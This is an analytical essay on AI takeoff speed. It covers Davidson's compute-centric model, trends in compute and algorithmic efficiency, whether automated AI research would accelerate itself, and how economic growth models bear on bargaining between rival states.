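In Davidson's model, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably hand the tasks to AI after at most a year of preparation. At the start of takeoff, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

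The takeoff lasts as long as effective compute takes to grow from the amount needed to train AI that can do a fifth of tasks to the amount needed for AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess is that this is an increase by a factor of 10,000, from 10³² to 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. The evidence is thin. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early language models, suggests a factor of about 100,000, while the relation between brain size and intelligence suggests about 100. He considers any factor from 10 up to 100 million plausible.

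In compute-centric models, the speed of AI capability growth is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run. Effective compute is the product of algorithmic efficiency, chip performance per dollar, and dollars spent on chips.

In the model, AI speeds up investment, chip research and algorithm research. Once AI can do about 6 percent of tasks, investors recognize its value and put in much more money. AI then takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms. It also raises economic output, which pays for more chips.

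If AI takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research effort by at least 1/(1 − x). Running many more copies of the AI increases research effort further, but the tasks that only people can do limit the gain. Under Davidson's best guess for this bottleneck, the multiplier cannot exceed 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks would therefore multiply research effort by between two and eight.

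In a simple calculation, rising investment alone would close the 10,000-fold gap in about eight years. Davidson's estimate rose to twelve years when he added further bottlenecks, then fell to about five when he included AI's contribution to research. He also ran 10,000 simulations with varying inputs, which gave a median of 2.9 years. The median was lower because the typical simulated gap was only about 2,000-fold and because AI research might be easier to automate than other work.

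| Years from 20 to 100 percent of tasks | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulation with much lower training requirements | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own judgement | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

His own range is wider because the model leaves out both sudden jumps in capability and everyday delays, such as the time it takes to gather data.

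In the baseline example, a shift lasting 2.9 years breaks the deal if it raises the rising state's chance of winning by more than about 28 percentage points. For a shift lasting 0.8 years, the threshold is about 22 percentage points. If the shift is spread evenly over 12.5 years, no rise is large enough to break the deal.

However, military power may shift more slowly than AI capability grows. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that going from using AI in 20 percent of economic tasks to using it in more than 95 percent would take about ten years, even if AI became able to do those tasks in only three. By this test, a steady shift over ten years could not break the baseline deal. But he also expects competition to shorten the delay between capability and use in strategically important fields, which probably include the military.

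Growth in the model accelerates as full automation approaches. In the median results, algorithmic efficiency has a doubling time of 2.4 years five years before full automation, 1.2 years two years before, and about ten weeks one year before. A rival observing only the early years would see little sign of the later acceleration.

### What the forecast depends on

Davidson varied one input at a time. The computation needed for full automation mattered most, followed by the size of the gap, the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research.

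Lower training requirements shorten the takeoff in two ways. If full automation requires only 1,000 times more training compute than is used today, the gap between automating 20 percent of tasks and automating all of them cannot be larger than that. Developers would also reach the 20 percent mark while using a small fraction of the world's chips, so they could speed up progress by devoting more of those chips to a single training run. This accounts for many of the takeoffs shorter than a year.

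If the difficulty of full automation is held fixed, a smaller gap between partial and full automation makes the takeoff shorter but also later, because partly capable AI has less time to help. In Davidson's experiments with the model, shortening the takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three years. A rival would have longer to prepare before the takeoff but less time to respond during it.

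This trade-off may not hold outside the model. High costs of fitting AI into workplaces, for instance, could both lengthen the takeoff and delay full automation. The model treats such inputs separately, so changing one at a time can misrepresent how they would move together.

### Objections to the model

One objection is that more computation may not be enough, because AI might need new ideas before it can reason reliably in unfamiliar situations, and it might run short of good training data, a limit the model does not include. Davidson has replied that abstract reasoning may come with scale and that AI-generated data may prove better than ordinary web text, though he accepts that needing new algorithms could cause long delays. Capability has continued to rise since 2023, which weakens the objection but does not rule out a later obstacle.

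In the model, AI also raises economic output without the usual delays, and part of that output pays for more AI. Davidson concedes that this is unrealistic but thinks the share of output that goes into AI matters more than total output. The evidence so far supports him, because investors have spent heavily on AI before it has transformed the economy. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output.

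The penalty for parallel research is harder to settle. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that two research teams may make the same discovery, so doubling the number of teams may not double output as it would with factories. Secretive companies racing one another are especially likely to duplicate work, so the penalty could be larger than Davidson assumed. Davidson has replied that a developer could run fewer copies of an AI at higher speed, which is impossible with human researchers. In that case, a large penalty would slow progress before full automation but make full automation arrive more abruptly.

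A more technical problem is that the model extrapolates the computation needed for automation below 20 percent from the gap between the requirements for 20 percent and full automation. If new evidence raised the estimated requirement for full automation 1,000-fold but left the one for 20 percent unchanged, the model would cut the computation needed for 5 percent automation by a factor of about 12, and the investment boom would start earlier. There is no obvious reason why the first tasks should need less computation because the final ones need more.

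The model also assumes a fixed set of tasks. If automation creates new work that AI cannot do, AI that can perform every task from 2020 will not have automated everything. Davidson suggests raising the training requirement to cover new tasks, but the requirement would then change during the takeoff, which the model cannot represent.

The simulated percentiles therefore reflect uncertainty about the model's inputs, but not about whether its structure is right.

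### How the inputs have changed since 2023

All three inputs have grown faster than Davidson assumed for the early part of the investment boom. The table compares his assumptions with later measurements from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) and other sources discussed below. Spending on AI chips alone is hard to isolate, so the second row uses the capital spending of the largest cloud companies, which is growing by about 70 percent a year.

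| Input | Davidson's assumed doubling time | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | about 3 years at first | 1.7 years |
| Spending on chips | about 3 years | about 16 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 2.2 years | about 5 to 8 months |

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. If algorithms also become three to six times more efficient each year, effective compute grows 15 to 30 times a year and doubles every two and a half to three months.

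At that pace, developers would close a 10,000-fold gap in about 2.7 to 3.4 years. This is close to Davidson's median, but his estimate depends on AI speeding up research, whereas current growth rates would be enough on their own here. The match is weak evidence because the size of the gap is still a guess. A 100-fold gap would take less than two years to close, and a 100-million-fold gap would take five to seven.

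The figure for algorithms is also much less certain than the one for computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) converts gains in capability into the extra computation that would have produced them. On its capability scale, better algorithms add about 0.297 units a year when computation stays the same, and multiplying computation by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168. A year of better algorithms therefore adds as much capability as multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But estimates based on three different families of models range from 1 to 50, and a second method gives about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

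At the lower end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 2.83-fold a year and questions what such numbers measure. Some innovations save more computation in larger training runs, so measured efficiency improves as developers build larger models, even if nobody discovers anything new. Measured progress can also look unlimited or non-existent depending on which older model is used for comparison.

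Models that multiply growth in computation by growth in efficiency treat the two as independent. But if larger training runs cause much of the measured efficiency gain, slower growth in computation would also slow growth in efficiency.

### Measuring capability directly

Effective compute measures what goes into AI rather than what AI can do. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks mostly involve software. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

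The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates the rate for models without this ability at 6 points a year.

At recent rates, a year of progress multiplies effective compute by 15 to 30, multiplies the time horizon by about 17, and adds 14 points to the index. The index has no natural zero, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80. A doubled time horizon means that AI can complete tasks twice as long, but we can infer little from this about other kinds of tasks, and even less about military power.

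There is also no stable conversion rate between these measures. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They found that the time horizon rises roughly with the 0.45th power of training compute, so ten times as much compute makes it a little less than three times as long. By this relation, a time horizon that doubles every seven months corresponds to effective compute growing about 14-fold a year, in line with the estimates above. But doubling every 89 days would require more than 500-fold growth a year, which is above the top of the measured range.

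The relation between effective compute and time horizon has probably changed, perhaps because training models to reason improves performance on long tasks more than its effect on measured compute would imply. This complicates the bargaining calculation because two states' AI could be far apart in effective compute but much closer in time horizon, or the reverse.

### If growth in computation slows

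Recent growth in computation may be hard to sustain. OpenAI's total computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep outgrowing the industry only until they use most of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that together they had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started from 20 percent and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years.

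After that, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Even without that, it does not expect progress to stop, since chips would keep improving and constant spending would still add to the stock for years. A single training run could also take a larger share of the companies' chips, most of which serve users or run experiments.

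A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a takeoff shorter than that would have to run mainly on chips already installed or on order.

Whitfill and colleagues work out what a slowdown would do to the time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training computation. Efficiency improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ,

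where E is the computation available for experiments, λ is the gain from using more of it, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If the horizon also rises with a fixed power of effective compute, its growth rate is proportional to that of computation. Halving the growth rate of computation then halves the growth rate of the horizon. Adding human researchers to the model barely changes this: horizon growth falls by about 45 percent instead of 50.

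In OpenAI's own projections, growth in computation slows from about 2028. Under those projections, this approach predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. Completing them 80 percent of the time takes seven years longer than the old trend implies. The horizon has recently grown much faster than that trend, so these dates are probably too late, but the delay may still be a fair estimate of a slowdown's effect.

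The evidence for a power law with a fixed exponent is suggestive. Such a law fits the two model families well over about four orders of magnitude of computation, though the curve flattens somewhat for the largest models.

The table applies the same reasoning to the 10,000-fold gap, as an illustration rather than a forecast. The calculation uses a scenario in which growth in training computation slows from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing. The last column gives the total rise in the leader's chance of winning that would break the baseline deal if the power shift took as long as closing the gap.

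| Annual growth of computation and algorithmic efficiency | Doubling time of effective compute | Time to close the gap | Total shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times and 3 times | 3.1 months | 3.4 years | 29 points |
| 2.5 times and 3 times | 4.1 months | 4.6 years | 32 points |
| 2.5 times and 1.9 times | 5.4 months | 6.0 years | 37 points |

In the last row, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to computation, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. The takeoff becomes almost twice as long, but the threshold rises by only 8 points. Their assumption also rules out the possibility that AI researchers keep improving algorithms at an accelerating rate without more chips, in which case a slowdown in computation would add much less time to the takeoff.

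## Whether automated AI research would accelerate itself

A slowdown in computation would matter less if AI systems could keep improving their own software. Software here means everything other than hardware that raises AI capability, including algorithms, code, training data and the way a company organizes its research. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a developer can use a better algorithm in the next round of research almost immediately. Progress could still slow as good ideas become harder to find.

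### The feedback equation

The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithmic efficiency can also describe research done by AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ.

A now stands for the overall quality of the software, so doubling A halves the computation developers need for the same result. E is the work of human or AI researchers, rather than the computation available for experiments. As before, λ is the gain from more research effort, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

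Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, E^λ / A^β. With a fixed research staff, this rate falls by a factor of 2^β each time A doubles, so progress slows. AI companies have so far made up for this by hiring quickly and buying more computing power.

Once AI systems do all the research, research effort no longer depends on hiring. If each copy of an AI needs half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Research effort is then proportional to A, so the growth rate of software becomes proportional to A^(λ−β).

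Each doubling of A therefore multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, even though AI does all the work and the number of artificial researchers keeps rising. Equivalently, growth accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort, is above 1.

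The table shows how much this difference matters if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The first row uses the central values from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), and the other rows are illustrative.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings (a 512-fold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
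| 0.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 0.14 | 91% | 28 months |
| 0 | 100% | 41 months |
| −0.2 | 115% | 75 months |

### A tenfold acceleration in 17 months

Chan and colleagues started from estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived from the history of three subfields of AI research. These average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, hence the difference of 0.39. The 4.5 months come from a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the computation needed for training.

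The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth about 16 days. Together, the nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Taken literally, the equation makes A infinite after 19 months. Chan and colleagues do not expect this, because r must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches computational and physical limits.

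The evidence that r is now above 1 is also weaker than these precise figures suggest. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but their 90 percent ranges run from 0.73 to 2.1, from 0.38 to 2.7 and from 1.07 to 3.2. Two of the three ranges include values below 1, at which progress would fade. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which could bias the result in either direction. Larger training runs may also account for some of the measured software progress, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. But most such estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would raise r if counted.

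The value of λ is also surprisingly high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6, whereas other models in this literature cap λ at 1 to allow for duplicated work. The value matters because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, while historical growth rates are mainly evidence about their ratio. With the same ratio, a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 44 months if it were 0.5.

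The calculation also starts from today's pace of progress, although full automation would itself make that pace jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computation to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, provided that expert-level AI takes about as much computation to run as current systems, while leading AI companies employ thousands. If λ were 1.40, a thousandfold increase in researchers would immediately make progress about 16,000 times faster, which is not credible. Economists have tested the equation only against growth rates of a few percent a year, so it may not hold for such large increases in research effort.

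### How strong the feedback is today

AI already contributes to AI companies' research but has not fully automated it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how large this contribution must be for progress to accelerate without growth in staff or computation.

They treat the loop as a chain. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the previous one rises by 1 percent. The strength of the whole loop is the product of its elasticities, so one weak link can prevent an acceleration. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

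returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1.

As before, r is the returns to research. Chan and colleagues assume that under full automation, research effort rises in proportion to software quality, so the other two terms multiply to 1 and only r matters. While people still do part of the work, the two terms multiply to less than 1, so r has to be higher.

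Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which multiplying computation by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. For automated research to accelerate itself, each additional point must then add at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

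The available evidence suggests an effect smaller than 15 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI clearly benefited programmers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, whereas 15 percent per point would have compounded to more than ninefold. Even 9 percent is probably too high, because human labour is only one input to research, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the benefit.

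The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the returns to research. If the returns are 1.4, the threshold is about 11 percent per point. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the returns are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, below the observed 9 percent. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 18 percent.

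They also expect that the effect of each point is growing. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9 percent is an average over 16 points, which could hide a recent increase. For example, if productivity doubled over the first ten points and doubled again over the last six, the recent rate would be about 12 percent. More capable AI also earns revenue that pays for more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues left this loop out of their estimate because it works more slowly.

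Even a feedback loop above the threshold might accelerate research only briefly. Suppose training an AI requires two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed no computation, total efficiency would only double. AI research systems are likely to help most where a computer can check the results quickly, as with code and mathematics. They might therefore get much better at optimizing algorithms while improving slowly at work that is harder to check.

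### What the laboratories have measured

AI companies have published several figures on how much of their research AI does. The table lists those cited by Chan et al. and Cunningham et al.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025 | Anthropic |
| Research work at Anthropic that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 26% in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year | Anthropic |
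| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers | 64% in April 2026, compared with 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computation spent on running AI for coding | up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
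| Productivity gain from using AI | about fourfold | Anthropic's staff, estimating their own |
| Productivity gain from using AI | 1.4- to twofold | technical workers, in a METR survey |

All these figures except those from METR's survey come from companies assessing their own products. For the 26 percent figure, Anthropic divided its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far each was automated. It published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

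The figures are also hard to reconcile. Davidson's formula for partial automation implies that handing 26 percent of research tasks to AI would multiply research effort by between 1.4 and 2.5. That range is closer to METR's survey results than to the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported, although AI also helps people with the other 74 percent of tasks. More code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries either. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

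None of these measures directly gives the number needed for the feedback condition. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how many technical advances come from AI, and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI. They found almost no public data on how companies divide this spending.

### Would experiments run short of chips?

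AI researchers need computation to test their ideas. If a hundred times as many automated researchers shared the same chips, most of them might be waiting to run experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how far additional thinking can replace additional computation. Using data from 2014 to 2024, when computation became much cheaper relative to researchers, they measured how strongly OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards computation.

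If the resulting elasticity of substitution is above 1, more thinking can make up for a lack of computation, for instance through better choice of experiments, and software accelerates whenever λ exceeds β. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many researchers there are, and software could accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier. In that case, even a fixed human staff could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

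Two estimates of how readily thinking can replace computation in AI research lead to opposite conclusions. The first, 2.58, means that thinking readily replaces computation. The second, −0.10, is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

The estimates differ because the first counts raw computation, while the second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment requires more computation, so a company with ten times as many chips may be able to run no more experiments than before. Better algorithms do not ease this limit, because they make computation go further by the same proportion for experiments and for the largest models.

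Both estimates rest on weak data, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computation that year, and final training runs only 10 percent. A constant error in this ratio would affect the estimates little, but the ratio may well have changed over time. The assumption is especially problematic for the second estimate, because it puts training computation in both the quantity to be explained and the explanation.

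The disagreement is about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can already extrapolate from very small models, and that further research might improve this. If AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, they could run more useful experiments on the same chips, but a fixed ability to extrapolate would not be enough to remove the bottleneck.

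### More capable AI or cheaper AI

In the basic equation, quality and quantity are interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work a given amount of computation produces.

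In this model, software progress accelerates only if AI capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. If capability lags, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI cannot do. If efficiency lags, AI takes on more tasks but has to spread the same chips across all of them.

Tadepalli compares gains in AI efficiency with growth in research staff. The computation needed to run AI at a given level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1 for self-acceleration.

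Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all the tasks in AI research and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. If research tasks vary in length the way METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. The ratio for capability is 3.45, counting only growth from better software.

Both ratios are above 1, but their 95 percent ranges are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence, that figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws, which is a sturdier finding. Knowing the true rate of efficiency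 progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether software accelerates, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so a shortage of chips could prevent an acceleration even if both conditions hold. It also leaves out the possibility that AI could choose research directions better than any person, which could make an acceleration more likely.

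Other estimates of the returns to research are also close to the threshold. In Tadepalli's comparison, two papers from the research organization Forethought give a range of 1 to 4 (Eth and Davidson) and a central value of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 (Davidson and Houlden). A study of computer chess gives 0.83. If r is 1.2 and β is 1.01, a tenfold acceleration takes about 31 months instead of 17.

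Forecasters have been more doubtful. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because AI could build its successors without building each one faster than the last.

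### How long each round of improvement takes

The feedback equation describes continuous improvement, but real systems improve in steps. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" to mean the time one pass through the feedback loop takes. It can be seconds for changes to the program that directs an AI model, months for a better training process, and decades for a new way of making chips.

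If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, growth cannot become infinite by a particular date, because only a finite number of generations fit into the time available. Infinite growth by that date would require generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit. For example, if the first generation took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years.

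Training runs for the most advanced models can take three months or longer, but in the 17-month calculation the ninth doubling takes only 16 days. If training still took three months at that point, each generation would have to be more than 50 times as efficient as the previous one to keep that pace. Developers could avoid some of the delay by improving a model after its main training run, or by shortening training runs as they become more efficient. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much either approach could help.

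Ord therefore finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Growth would speed up while AI was taking over research and generation times were falling, then settle into a steady exponential at a much higher rate, and finally level off as software approached its limits. The steady phase could still be extremely fast. If each generation took a month and doubled the software's quality, the software would improve 4,096-fold in a year.

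Ord also warns against reading too much into METR's time horizon as a measure of progress. It would become infinite if AI stopped making mistakes on the kinds of tasks METR tests, but such an AI might still be unable to learn on the job as people do.

### Where the acceleration would stop

Several limits could end the acceleration. Neural networks may have a maximum efficiency, and AI could run out of useful training data in fields where results are slow or costly to check. Chan and colleagues are uncertain how much progress is possible before r falls below 1.

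The next table shows what would happen if software kept accelerating with λ − β = 0.39 and then suddenly reached a limit. These illustrative calculations assume no shortage of computation for experiments and no minimum generation time.

| Total improvement possible | Time to reach the limit | Final pace compared with today's | Progress in the last 12 months, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
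| 100-fold | 16 months | 6 times | 2.2 years |
| 10,000-fold | 18.5 months | 36 times | 4.4 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 19 months | about 220 times | 6.8 years |

Raising the limit on software improvement from 100-fold to a million-fold lengthens the acceleration by only about three months, because most of the improvement comes at the very end.

Davidson's takeoff requires a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, which chips and algorithms together would take about 3.4 years to supply at recent growth rates. If AI research were already fully automated when the takeoff began, software alone could supply the same increase in about 18.5 months. If the power shift also took about 18.5 months, the total shift needed to break the baseline deal would fall from 29 percentage points to 24.

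As in Davidson's model, a rival would have little warning. In the first 12 months, software would improve about 13-fold, compared with about sixfold at today's pace. Over the next six and a half months, it would improve by a further factor of nearly 800.

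## Economic growth models, and what growth does to the stakes

Much of what rival states divide comes from factories, power plants and supply chains, which change far more slowly than software. A 10,000-fold improvement in software over a year and a half would therefore not make the economy 10,000 times larger. Economic models estimate how fast output would respond. The growth rate also affects the bargain directly, because faster growth puts more of the value at stake in the future, and neither state can bind itself to what it will do then.

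### When machines can replace workers

In today's economy, machines and workers need each other. A second excavator is of little use without a second driver. A country can keep adding machines but not people, so its long-run growth depends on making each worker more productive, which rich countries have done at about 2 percent a year.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what changes when machines can do the workers' jobs. (The final version appeared in 2026.) In the simplest case, output is

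Y = aK + bL,

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and a is roughly how many new machines one machine can build in a year. Suppose a is 1, people invest a fifth of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 15 percent a year, and output soon grows almost as fast, doubling in about five years. (These numbers are illustrative.) If research also raises a, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

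The main argument for explosive growth is that once factories can manufacture substitutes for human workers, population no longer limits the economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines such growth as ten times faster than is typical in today's leading economies, or roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. At that rate, output would double every three or four years. The paper puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warns against much confidence in that estimate.

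Land and natural resources could still hold growth back. If they earn a fixed share of income and machines earn almost all the rest, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the resource share. With a share of 5 percent, technological progress of 1 percent a year produces growth of 20 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek say the actual share is below 5 percent and not noticeably rising. But if the economy came to depend on a resource that nothing could replace, that resource's share of income would rise and growth would eventually stall.

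### Growth while people still do some of the work

These simple models start when machines can already do everything, whereas *GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of the transition to that point. As in Davidson's takeoff model, investment in chips and algorithms lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and part of the extra output pays for more investment. "Digital workers" carry out the tasks, using the computation that training does not need.

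The key parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here is between tasks rather than between thinking and computation. If σ is below 1, every task is essential and the scarce ones become bottlenecks. GATE's default corresponds to a σ of about 0.61.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found these bottlenecks surprisingly weak. In their model, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent once it has automated 50 to 70 percent. They also added three obstacles: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers who cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks.

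Some of the model's predictions are already implausible. It put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, while actual spending is only now approaching $1 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider its default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model assumes that firms use AI for a task as soon as AI can do it, and that AI needs no robots to replace manual workers. But it also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would raise growth. Epoch AI recommends using the results to understand how the process works rather than as precise predictions.

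### The tasks that remain slow

Many economists expect much less growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these bottlenecks "weak links" because the least productive tasks limit total output. They set σ at 0.3, which makes tasks much harder to substitute for one another than in GATE.

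Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Cognitive work accounts for about a third of GDP. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.3, doing all of that work infinitely well would raise output by less than a fifth. Output would rise by 87 percent with GATE's value of σ, and would more than triple with a σ of 0.75.

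These are one-time gains, so growth also depends on how fast they arrive. An 87 percent increase spread over four years is about 17 percent a year. Growth can stay high if AI keeps automating new tasks, because weak links end it only when automation stops.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two scenarios. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at today's growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The second scenario starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate.

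The numbers come from a draft marked preliminary. Bayesian Investor's 2026 blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* cites 13 percent growth by 2040 in the fastest case, a figure that may come from a later draft. The blogger expects at least 30 percent, because automation may come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

Their historical evidence is also less solid than the formula. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks industries had automated and when, a method they call heroic. They estimate that machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points. The slow growth in the first simulation depends on this measurement, though the theory of weak links does not.

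A scenario exercise from the Anthropic Institute (Jones, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) covers most of the range between the two camps. It finds that modest AI progress would add less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and growth reaches 15 percent a year.

### When industries speed one another up

Progress in one industry can also make research in another more productive. Better chips help developers write better software, which in turn helps chip designers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. A software loop too weak to accelerate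 by itself could therefore accelerate with help from progress in other industries and the economic loop.

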